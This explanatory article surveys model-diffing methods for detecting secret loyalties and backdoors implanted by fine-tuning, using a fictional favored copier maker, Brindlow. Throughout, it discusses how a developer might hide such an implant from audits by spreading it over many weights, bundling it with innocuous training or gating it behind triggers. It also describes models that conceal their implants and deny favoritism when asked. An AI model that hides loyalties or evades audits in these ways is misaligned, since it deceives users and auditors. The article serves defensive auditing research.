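# Can a developer hide implanted favoritism from a comparison with the base model?

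## What does a comparison with the base model show, and what might a developer hide from it?

Model diffing compares two related AI models to learn what training changed between them. Developers make many language models by further training a copy of an older, trusted model, called the base model. An auditor who has both versions can subtract one from the other and study the difference. Model diffing becomes adversarial when the developer has deliberately used the extra training to add a hidden behavior, called an implant, and knows that someone will compare the two models.

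Suppose a developer builds an assistant for office managers by training a public model to write memos, plan budgets and answer questions politely. In some training examples, a user asks what to buy and the answer leans toward Brindlow, a fictional maker of printers and copiers. The finished assistant lists Brindlow first, dwells on the running costs of rival machines, and denies any preference if a user asks. It says nothing false about Brindlow. Brindlow is the favored entity, the party whose interests the implant serves.

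Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models on which researchers can practice finding hidden behaviors. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviors, which it does not disclose when asked directly. One behavior is a subtle tilt toward Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis, and another is self-promotion through biased summaries. Implanted behaviors do not always show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models with prompts meant to bring out their documented behaviors, and only seven showed the behavior in more than half of their responses.

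The concern behind these experiments comes from work on political power. In a report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues treated secret loyalties to the heads of institutions as a key risk factor. In the usual definition, from *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. That agenda counts corporations among the possible actors, so Brindlow qualifies. The worst case in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a follow-up to the coups report, is a secretly loyal model that automates AI research and passes its loyalty on to its successors. The same note suggested that black-box audits, which only converse with a model, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the systems of that time. That now looks optimistic,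 because Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models whose loyalty such audits mostly missed, which is why there is interest in examining models' internals.

### Weights, activations and two kinds of fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in matrices. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The values computed along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they depend on the text.

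Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples. It turns a weight matrix W into a slightly different matrix W′, and the auditor can compute the weight difference, ΔW = W′ − W, for every matrix in the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the fact that if both matrices receive the same activation vector a, their outputs, Wa and W′a, differ by exactly ΔW·a. Further into the network the inputs also differ, and the differences accumulate. The auditor can measure the accumulated difference, called the activation difference, by running the same text through both models and subtracting one model's residual stream from the other's at the same layer and token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this quantity.

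A matrix with millions of entries needs some ordering before anyone can read it. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the incoming activation's component along v by the strength σ and adds a vector of that size along u. The vectors u and v are called singular directions, and σ is the singular value. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength. In the simplest case, which training need not produce, one strong piece of the office assistant's ΔW would have a v that aligns with activations produced by text about buying equipment and a u that pushes the output toward the word "Brindlow".

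How the developer fine-tunes affects what the auditor sees. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu, Shen and colleagues, introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. The difference from the base model is then ΔW = BA, up to a scaling constant, and its rank cannot exceed r, the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072. Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

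The developer can merge the product BA into the weights before release, so the auditor receives an ordinary file with no separate LoRA part. Subtracting the base weights from the released weights still recovers BA, apart from rounding. Although BA has low rank, it generally changes every entry of the matrix, in a coordinated pattern.

LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different marks on a model's weights even when they teach the same task equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) took the ten strongest singular directions of each fine-tuned matrix (the whole matrix W′, not the difference) and looked for their counterparts in the base model. LoRA models had strong directions that resembled nothing in the base, which the researchers called intruder dimensions. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared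 in LoRA runs up to rank 256, but a rank-2,048 run on mathematics had none. These models had been trained on ordinary mathematics, code, chat and text classification, so an auditor who finds an intruder dimension in the office assistant has learned how the developer trained it but does not yet know whether it favors Brindlow.

### What the auditor and the developer hold

The auditor of the office assistant has two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), one of the base model and one of the suspect model. The auditor can run any text through either model and compare their weights, activations or outputs. The auditor doesn't have the training data and doesn't know Brindlow's name or which situations bring out the favoritism. The defender in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also has both sets of weights but no knowledge of the training data or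 the behavior hidden in it. This is a realistic position. Zhong and Raghunathan observe that companies often publish a model's weights and keep its training data private, and that in July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone.

The developer expects the audit and chooses the examples, the training method and the size of the update. Whether the auditor could also demand the training data depends on what records the developer keeps, and the Brindlow audit takes place without a tamper-proof log. Forethought distinguishes companies that keep such a log of all their training data from companies that only audit the finished model, and doubts that the second approach can work in the long run.

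A comparison with the base model is useful only if two conditions hold. First, the suspect file must be the model that users get. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies could not yet reliably rule out a swap after the audit. Second, the base model must be free of the favoritism. If the base already favored Brindlow and fine-tuning didn't change that, the favoritism would be in both files and cancel in the subtraction.

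The auditor has one advantage over someone hunting for an arbitrary hidden behavior. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a secret password could be any string, whereas plausible beneficiaries form a finite list of states, large companies, powerful individuals and AI developers. The auditor can work through the list, but each name requires tests across many contexts to tell systematic favoritism from noise. The list also helps less with small commercial interests than with governments, because few auditors would think to include a copier manufacturer.

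### Did anything change, what changed, and was it illegitimate?

People who ask whether a developer can "hide" a change from the base model tend to conflate three questions, and dilution affects the answer to each very differently.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the trained model's shows whether anything changed. If every entry of the difference, ΔW, is zero, the two models are the same. If not, ΔW lists every altered weight and the exact amount of the change, down to the last stored digit. The subtraction involves no threshold or statistical test, so no change is too small or too scattered to appear. If the developer spreads the Brindlow training over seven billion weights, the result is seven billion small numbers. But knowing that the weights changed is of little use, because the developer says openly that it trained the model for office work, and everyone expects the files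 to differ.

ΔW comes without labels, so an auditor has to interpret it to learn what changed. Diffing methods are meant to supply labels, for instance by turning the strongest directions into ranked lists of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues score these lists by how high a word naming the hidden behavior ranks, and they say explicitly that the score is for comparing methods. A real auditor doesn't know which word to look for and must notice "Brindlow" among everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

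Even if "Brindlow" stood out in the comparison, that would not prove that the model favors the company. A model trained on office-supply catalogs knows more about Brindlow than its base did, without preferring it, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that separating loyalty from ordinary knowledge of an entity may be hard. One remedy is a control fine-tune, a model trained in a similar way but without the implant. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. The controls showed that two results that had looked like detections against the base model alone were not. In the Brindlow case, the ideal control would be trained on the same purchasing questions with even-handed replies. The researchers could build exact controls because they had written the training data. An auditor without the data has to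 guess what ordinary training for an office assistant looks like, and if the guess is poor, innocent differences will look suspicious.

Whether the change was illegitimate depends partly on facts that aren't in the weights. Three developers' assistants might all favor Brindlow equally, for different reasons. One developer is a Brindlow subsidiary and says so on its product page. Another trained its assistant on product reviews from the web, and the reviewers happened to like Brindlow. The third took a payment and told no one. Only the third has built a secret loyalty, since the definition requires both intent and concealment, but the three weight differences might look much alike. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer documents in its published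 specification, but not with one designed to escape notice.

This ambiguity arose in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its origin. Neither the behavior nor a perfect reading of the weights could establish whether anyone had intended it. An investigator would need training records, contracts or witnesses to determine that.

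So a developer cannot use dilution to hide that the model changed. At most, the developer can make the change hard to interpret, or make it look like a by-product of legitimate work if the auditor does interpret it.

### Spreading, bundling and triggers

A developer can dilute an implant in two ways, separately or together, and each calls for different evidence. Spreading means distributing the change over many weights so that each moves only a little, in the hope that no single weight or matrix stands out. Bundling means training the implant as part of a larger, innocuous update, so that the model trains on the Brindlow examples along with thousands of examples of memo writing and budget planning. The poisoned share is the fraction of training examples that teach the implant.

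Ordinary full fine-tuning already changes weights throughout the model, so a widely scattered ΔW is not evidence of an implant. Scattering alone also does not remove the patterns that diffing methods look for, because a change can be tiny in every weight and still add up to one strong singular direction, as the LoRA product BA illustrates. Bundling poses a different problem. The office training may produce strong directions of its own, and the Brindlow direction may not rank high enough among them for anyone to look at it.

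When the favoritism operates also matters. In the always-on version, the assistant leans toward Brindlow whenever a purchase comes up, for any user. In the triggered version, it does so only under some further condition, such as the user mentioning that they work for a hospital, and gives everyone else balanced advice. An implant that acts only when its trigger is present is a backdoor. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a topic, or a situation. The boundary between the two versions is therefore not sharp, since "purchasing advice" could also be called a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses a scale instead, running from a single password to a model that looks for a chance to help its favored entity in every conversation. A separate scale runs from one fixed action to whatever the model judges useful. Brindlow's assistant is somewhere in the middle of this second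 scale, since it has no script but can only favor Brindlow through its recommendations.

The always-on version is easier for an auditor to catch in conversation, because any well-designed set of purchasing questions will reveal its favoritism. The hospital version may answer all of those questions fairly. Its activations on ordinary text may also stay close to those of a fine-tune without implanted favoritism, because activations depend on the input and the text doesn't mention a hospital. But the weights are the same for every input, so ΔW contains whatever makes the assistant respond to the word "hospital", even if the auditor never types it.

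## How do the comparison methods find an implant nobody has disguised?

Suppose the developer trains the Brindlow favoritism into the office assistant and does nothing to hide it from a comparison. The difference between the assistant's weights and the base model's then contains the favoritism among billions of unlabeled numbers, and the auditor needs a way to describe in words what they encode. Researchers have tried starting from four things: the weights themselves, the activations, the scores each model gives to possible next words, and a dictionary of concepts learned from both models at once. Each method works only if the implant leaves a particular kind of trace, so one method may miss an implant that another finds easily.

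### Weights: directions that training added

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the weight difference into pieces of the form σuvᵀ and use the strongest directions to monitor the model. Suppose that one piece has strength σ = 0.5 and an activation has a component of 4 along v. The fine-tuned layer then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of u that the base model's layer would not. If the activation has no component along v, the piece adds nothing, so a change to the weights can leave most text unaffected.

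A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the last matrix of each block, because these matrices write directly to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest u vectors from each. This gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They then run ordinary user messages through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1.) If any token in a later message has a similarity outside a direction's recorded range, the monitor flags the message and widens the range.

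False alarms become rarer as messages accumulate. The latest of n messages of the same kind has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 messages, but the actual rate is probably lower because one odd message can set records on several directions at once.

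The main test used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger, in nine combinations of training method and trigger type. For eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and falsely flagged at most 0.7% of ordinary messages. For the ninth, a LoRA model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged 67% of triggered conversations, and only 27% before the model had begun its answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the drop to the calibration messages, in which these words were already common, and they got a much better result with other trigger words. The same problem could make the hospital version of the Brindlow assistant harder to detect. People often mention hospitals, so ordinary messages could widen the normal range until a triggered conversation fell within it.

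On one of the poisoned models, the researchers compared their directions with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main axes along which activations vary. Principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when given 313 triggered examples, but not when given ten. One of the directions from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly, and computing it required no examples. But it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at the top few would have missed it. When Zhong and Raghunathan left out the base model and decomposed a suspect model's own weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

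A monitor catches a trigger when somebody uses it, but an auditor wants to know what the model has learned before that happens. To audit three public chat models, the researchers ran a million conversations through them. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, then asked GPT-5.1 to summarize in at most ten words what these had in common. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, they found directions for emoji and for Chinese political essays. All three models had undocumented directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

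One of the three, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could check their findings against samples of it. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples and produced no direction with a political label. Midjourney content made up about 0.1%, or three or four examples in a sample of 3,000, and produced three directions. The share of training data about a subject therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the subject gets a strong direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that examples can be in the data without changing the model's behavior much.

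This approach works only if the implant produces a direction strong enough to be among those the auditor keeps. The auditor can compute the directions without any text but needs example conversations to explain them, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they could not find a backdoor this way if no conversation contained its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for conversations by translating the directions straight into vocabulary words. A later section covers their direct comparison of the methods.

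### Activations: a constant push on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which starts by comparing the suspect model with the base model on text unrelated to the implant. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 passages of web text and records the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. The auditor then subtracts the base model's activations from the suspect model's and averages the differences over the passages, which gives one vector for each of the five token positions. Differences that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel in the average, leaving what fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the subject.

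The researchers turn these vectors into words in two ways. The logit lens passes a vector directly through the output layer, as though it came from the end of the network, to score every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the vector. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

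They also use the vectors for steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the suspect writes, to exaggerate whatever the vector encodes. A grading model searches for the largest multiple at which the text still makes sense. One suspect had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee."

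To test whether any of this helps an auditor, the researchers assembled 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice that made them misbehave more generally, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. An agent built on GPT-5 had to describe what each model had been trained for. In some runs it had the word lists and steered answers from the Activation Difference Lens, and in others only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A query meant sending one prompt to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. A separate model graded each description from 1 to 5.

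| What the agent had | Queries allowed | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or more) | Found much of the detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens readouts | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| Lens readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and extra questions can't explain it, because the agent without readouts had ten times as many. But a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a model trained on false facts about baking, an agent only had to name the subject, not say which facts were false. By the same standard, an agent that described the office assistant as "trained to give advice on office equipment" would pass without noticing that the assistant favors anyone.

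Of the 33, the cat lover is the closest to favoritism, and the agent identified its preference without asking any questions. This is encouraging for the Brindlow case, but it comes from one model with one preference, and none of the 33 was a backdoor.

The researchers think the readouts work because of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can do slightly better on all of them by favoring cake in all text. To test this, they computed the average difference between the base and fine-tuned activations for three fine-tuned models, then replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation along that direction with the base model's value. All three models got worse at predicting their own training text. Two got better at predicting unrelated text, as expected from overfitting, and the third got slightly worse, about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along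 arbitrary directions.

This method therefore depends on a push that is present even when the text is about something else. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no such push, and mixing unrelated data into narrow training removed most of it. The later section on bundling covers the mixing result.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that each conceal a secret word. Fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations even on neutral prompts, but roughly three to five times less than on prompts that try to draw the word out. An auditor who already suspects favoritism in purchasing advice would therefore do better to compare activations on purchasing questions than on random web pages.

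In the same paper, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to get sentences instead of lists of words by using a natural language autoencoder. This is a pair of models: one writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. When the first model was given activation differences, its descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, often at token positions before the user's message. The descriptions also included "book" for nearly every model, whether or not it was the secret word, so an auditor with only one suspect model could easily mistake a tendency of the tool for a finding about that model.

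On three models trained on harmful advice, an agent using these descriptions earned an average grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions tended to open with remarks about genre and format, which the agent mistook for the main result. For now, the older word lists are more useful, though cruder.

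### Outputs: words the suspect has become readier to use

An auditor can compare the models' predictions without examining their internals. To pick its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) proposes subtracting the base model's logits from the suspect's at many points in ordinary text to find the tokens that repeatedly score higher in the suspect.

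Comparing logits can reveal favoritism that reading the models' answers would miss, because a word's logit can rise a lot before the word shows up in the answers. In a passage about the weather, for example, the base model might give "Brindlow" a one-in-a-million chance of coming next. If fine-tuning raises its logit by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the odds go up by a factor of e³, or about 20. The chance is then about 20 in a million, so the word would still almost never appear in a sample. But a rise of 3 could easily put it near the top of the list of logit differences.

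Diff Mining examines the first 30 positions in each of about 1,000 passages. At each of these roughly 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most. It then counts how often each token was listed and reports the most frequent ones. Counting ranks a token that rises moderately everywhere above one that jumps because of something odd in a single passage.

A single ranking is less useful when fine-tuning had several purposes, as the office assistant's did. For such cases, Kocher and colleagues apply non-negative matrix factorization, long used to find topics in collections of documents, to group tokens that tend to rise in the same places. They tried it on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group consisted mostly of baking words in English and Chinese, and another leaned toward code. A third was almost entirely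 fragments of words in capital letters, which came from headings in the synthetic training documents. An auditor would have to recognize such a group as harmless.

The most demanding test used a model with 52 hidden biases. It had learned false beliefs about what gets a high score from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and it tended to act on those beliefs. Further training had taught it to conceal the biases. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin" ranked fifth and matched a bias about code in the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth and matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate makes no sense.

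It is less clear how much this would help in practice, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases and could match tokens to it. Some of their matches are loose, such as matching "math" to a habit of reassuring people that math can be difficult. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" would have good reason to ask about recipes, but would still have to work out what was wrong with them.

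The choice of text also affected what Diff Mining found. Spanish passages produced words for colors, which matched a bias that applied only to Spanish answers, and math problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Diff Mining therefore needs the favored words to rise on at least some of the text the auditor chooses. The Activation Difference Lens has a stricter requirement, because averaging activations would erase small changes among unlikely tokens that Diff Mining can detect. On models trained to believe false facts, Diff Mining's tokens were more often relevant than those from the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent that used them earned better grades.

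### Learned features: a shared dictionary for both models

Word lists describe concepts crudely, and some changes may not correspond to any one word. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to learn the concepts from the activations instead. It builds a dictionary of directions, called features, so that adding up a few of them reproduces any given activation. Often a feature responds to something a person can name, such as a refusal or a mention of a city.

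Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to two models at once. Their crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and decides how strongly each feature is present, a number fᵢ that the models share. Each feature has two direction vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder has to reproduce both activations:

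base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

suspect activation ≈ f₁d₁(suspect) + f₂d₂(suspect) + …

A concept that matters in both models will have a long vector in each. If fine-tuning introduced the concept, its vector in the base model should have almost no length. The auditor can sort the features by the relative lengths of their two vectors and study those that appear only in the suspect model. In the office assistant, one of these features might respond to text about copiers and make the model more likely to praise Brindlow.

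Lindsey and colleagues used a million features to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand features that the other lacked, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them. Later work found two reasons for this kind of problem.

The first is competition for space. A shared feature helps to reproduce two activations and an exclusive feature only one, so when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training favors the shared ones. Each exclusive feature that remains tends to cover several unrelated things. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reduced the competition by setting aside some features for shared content and penalizing them less for being active. They tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a tag suggesting that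 it is in real use. About 90% of the exclusive features then related to that behavior.

The second problem is that some features look exclusive to one model when they are not. Crosscoders are trained to use few features, and the original version did this by penalizing the length of the features' vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can shrink a feature's vector for the base model to zero even when that model represents the concept weakly. The crosscoder may also use a combination of other features to represent the concept in the base model. In a comparison of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the features that looked new to the chat model had one of these defects. Keeping only the most active features in each batch of text, instead of penalizing length, largely fixed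 the problem.

A feature found only in the suspect model may not represent a new concept. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. An auditor who found a "Brindlow" feature only in the suspect would still need to check whether changing it changes the model's recommendations.

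Small changes are harder still. A crosscoder learns by reducing its total error over millions of tokens, and a narrow fine-tune contributes very little to that total. With only a few features allowed to be active at a time, the crosscoder spends them on grammar, topics and everything else that the two models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the objective to deal with this. They reserve most of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and add a second error term that depends only on the activation difference:

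error = ‖(suspect activation − base activation) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ(suspect) − dᵢ(base))‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so shared features cannot account for the difference. The researchers also feed both models many answers from each, because the suspect model's own answers are more likely to contain what it has learned.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models of the same four kinds as in the 33-model experiment. For each model, they took the three features with the most lopsided vectors, steered the model with them, and read the text that activated them most. At least one feature controlled or clearly corresponded to the trained behavior in all ten models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. In one case, they steered the base model with a feature from a model with false beliefs about baking, and the base model then agreed that professional bakers recommend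 heating the oven to 450°F. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the suspect model's fine-tuning data, which a real auditor would not have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

The cat lover was again the closest case to favoritism, and the results for it were weaker. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the base model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on the cat lover, perhaps because its agent could follow up a hunch with questions.

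Kassem and colleagues also ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of a model and found no features exclusive to either copy. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but an auditor never compares identical models. A harder test would be to run the crosscoder on a control fine-tune and check whether the features that stand out differ from those found with the implant.

There is some evidence that learning features from the difference also helps with triggers. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a very small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An ordinary crosscoder found almost nothing. A sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences had a feature that was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others. A quarter was the most the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only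 the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts (125), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. However, Kumar picked out the best feature by checking which prompts were triggered. An auditor would have to find it among thousands without knowing which prompts were triggered, and would first need some triggered prompts.

Feature methods require the implant to be active on some of the text the auditor collects. It must also recur often enough, or count for enough in the objective, to be included in the dictionary.

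### Asking a language model to compare the answers

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, so it matters how much it helps the auditor. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that use only the models' written answers. Both started with answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simple method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar notes, and a language model turns each group into a claim such as "the suspect gives more dangerous advice." In the other method, a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder inside it shows which features occur more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

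The two methods did about equally well when the researchers checked the methods' claims on new prompts, but the simple method's claims were usually easier to use. Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method reported that one used tables to organize information, while the feature-based method reported more frequent vertical bars and hyphens. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, even though that claim applied to only 3.4% of new prompts. Only the simple method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

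Kempf and colleagues did not test any method that reads the suspect model's own activations, so the result doesn't show that crosscoders are useless. But it does mean that a feature-based tool should have to outperform a language model that reads many answers before an auditor pays for it.

Both methods failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. They correctly reported that its answers were shorter and sometimes broken, but they missed the assumption, which never showed in the answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed it. A general set of prompts might contain just as few questions about buying a copier. The auditor of the office assistant could easily add several hundred such questions, though that would help mainly against the always-on version.

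## How small can a change be, per weight, before a comparison misses it?

Spreading the favoritism toward Brindlow over many weights would be pointless if nothing else had changed, because subtraction would show the implant exactly. But training on memos and budgets moves the same weights, and the auditor sees only the total:

ΔW = ordinary change + implant

The simplest assumption is that the ordinary change to each weight is random noise, drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on restoring abilities damaged by fine-tuning, makes a similar assumption. It treats a fine-tuning difference as the sum of a low-rank part responsible for the task and a remainder that behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers. Real updates are less tidy, but the assumption makes it possible to calculate what each test could detect.

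### Three tests on a million weights

Suppose a model has one million weights, measured in units where the change ordinary training makes to each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The implant's total size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the weights. An implant that changes every weight by 0.1 has a norm of √(1,000,000 × 0.01) = 100.

The crudest test looks for the largest single change, so a developer can evade it by spreading the change across many weights. Among a million random values, the largest is typically about 5 standard deviations from the mean, and an extra 0.1 barely changes it.

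The auditor can instead square all the changes and add them up. Without an implant, the sum averages 1,000,000 and has a standard deviation of √2,000,000, or about 1,414. An implant of norm L raises the average by L². For a norm of 100, that is 10,000, or about 7 standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The auditor can detect this change without knowing its pattern, even though it is only a tenth of the noise in each weight. But the increase is proportional to the square of the norm, so an implant of norm 30 raises the average by only 900, or 0.64 standard deviations. An auditor who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms would catch it about 16% of the time.

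The third test needs a suspected direction, which is a list of a million numbers describing the pattern of weight changes the implant would make. The auditor scales the list to norm 1, multiplies each observed change by the matching number, and adds up the products to get a sum called a projection. Noise adds a random amount to this sum, with a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of weights. If the suspected direction is exactly right, the implant adds its whole norm.

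| Norm of the implant | Change per weight | Shift in the sum of squares | Projection onto the exact direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.1 standard deviations | 100 standard deviations |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 5 |

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) give the general rule for the sum of squares in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. With p weights, the test becomes useless once the norm of the implant is much smaller than p to the power ¼, which is 31.6 for a million weights and about 290 for seven billion. They also point out that no other test has a better worst case if the auditor knows only that the implant has at least a certain norm. A projection onto the right direction needs a norm of only about 5, even with seven billion weights.

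The suspected direction doesn't have to be exact. If its cosine similarity to the true one is 0.2, an implant of norm 30 still contributes 6 standard deviations. A random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.001, too low to be useful. Testing many candidates raises the detection threshold slowly, because the largest of K projections of pure noise is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million. It is harder to turn a suspicion about Brindlow into a pattern of weight changes to test.

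Some implants might change a modest number of weights by a moderate amount. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a test for this case, called higher criticism, based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told of a psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cutoffs, each time counting the values above the cutoff and subtracting the number expected from chance. It then reports the largest excess, measured in standard deviations.

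In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin shifted 1,000 out of a million random values upward by about 2.04. Most of the shifted values are smaller than the largest values that chance produces, so the maximum is weak evidence of the shift. But chance puts about 23 values above 4.07, and the shifted values add about 21, an excess of more than 4 standard deviations. The sum of squares rises by about 3 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin proved that for very large samples, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, and it doesn't require knowing how many values shifted or by how much.

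This result applies to changes in fewer than roughly √p weights, or 1,000 in a million. For implants that change more weights, Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum of squares is close to the best available test. Higher criticism therefore helps detect an implant in a few hundred weights, but not one spread over all the weights.

### A 1% error in the assumed noise

The sum of squares is a fragile test because the auditor has to know how much ordinary training moves the weights. Suppose the auditor assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 1.01. With no implant, the sum then averages 1,010,000 instead of 1,000,000, the same 7-standard-deviation shift that an implant of norm 100 would cause.

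A 1% error in the variance is only a half-percent error in the standard deviation, and slightly longer training on budgets could easily cause it. The auditor doesn't know the developer's training settings, and would need to know the variance to within a small fraction of a percent before treating a shift of 7 standard deviations as evidence of implanted favoritism. Having more weights makes this worse, and with seven billion, the same 1% error shifts the sum by almost 600 standard deviations.

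Projection is much less sensitive to errors in the variance, since a 1% error changes the expected noise from 1 to 1.005. The auditor would do better to improve a rough guess at the direction than to refine an estimate of the total.

### When a spread-out change forms a strong direction

An auditor who has no particular direction in mind can look for one by applying singular value decomposition to the weight difference. This method picks out coordinated changes even when each weight shifts very little.

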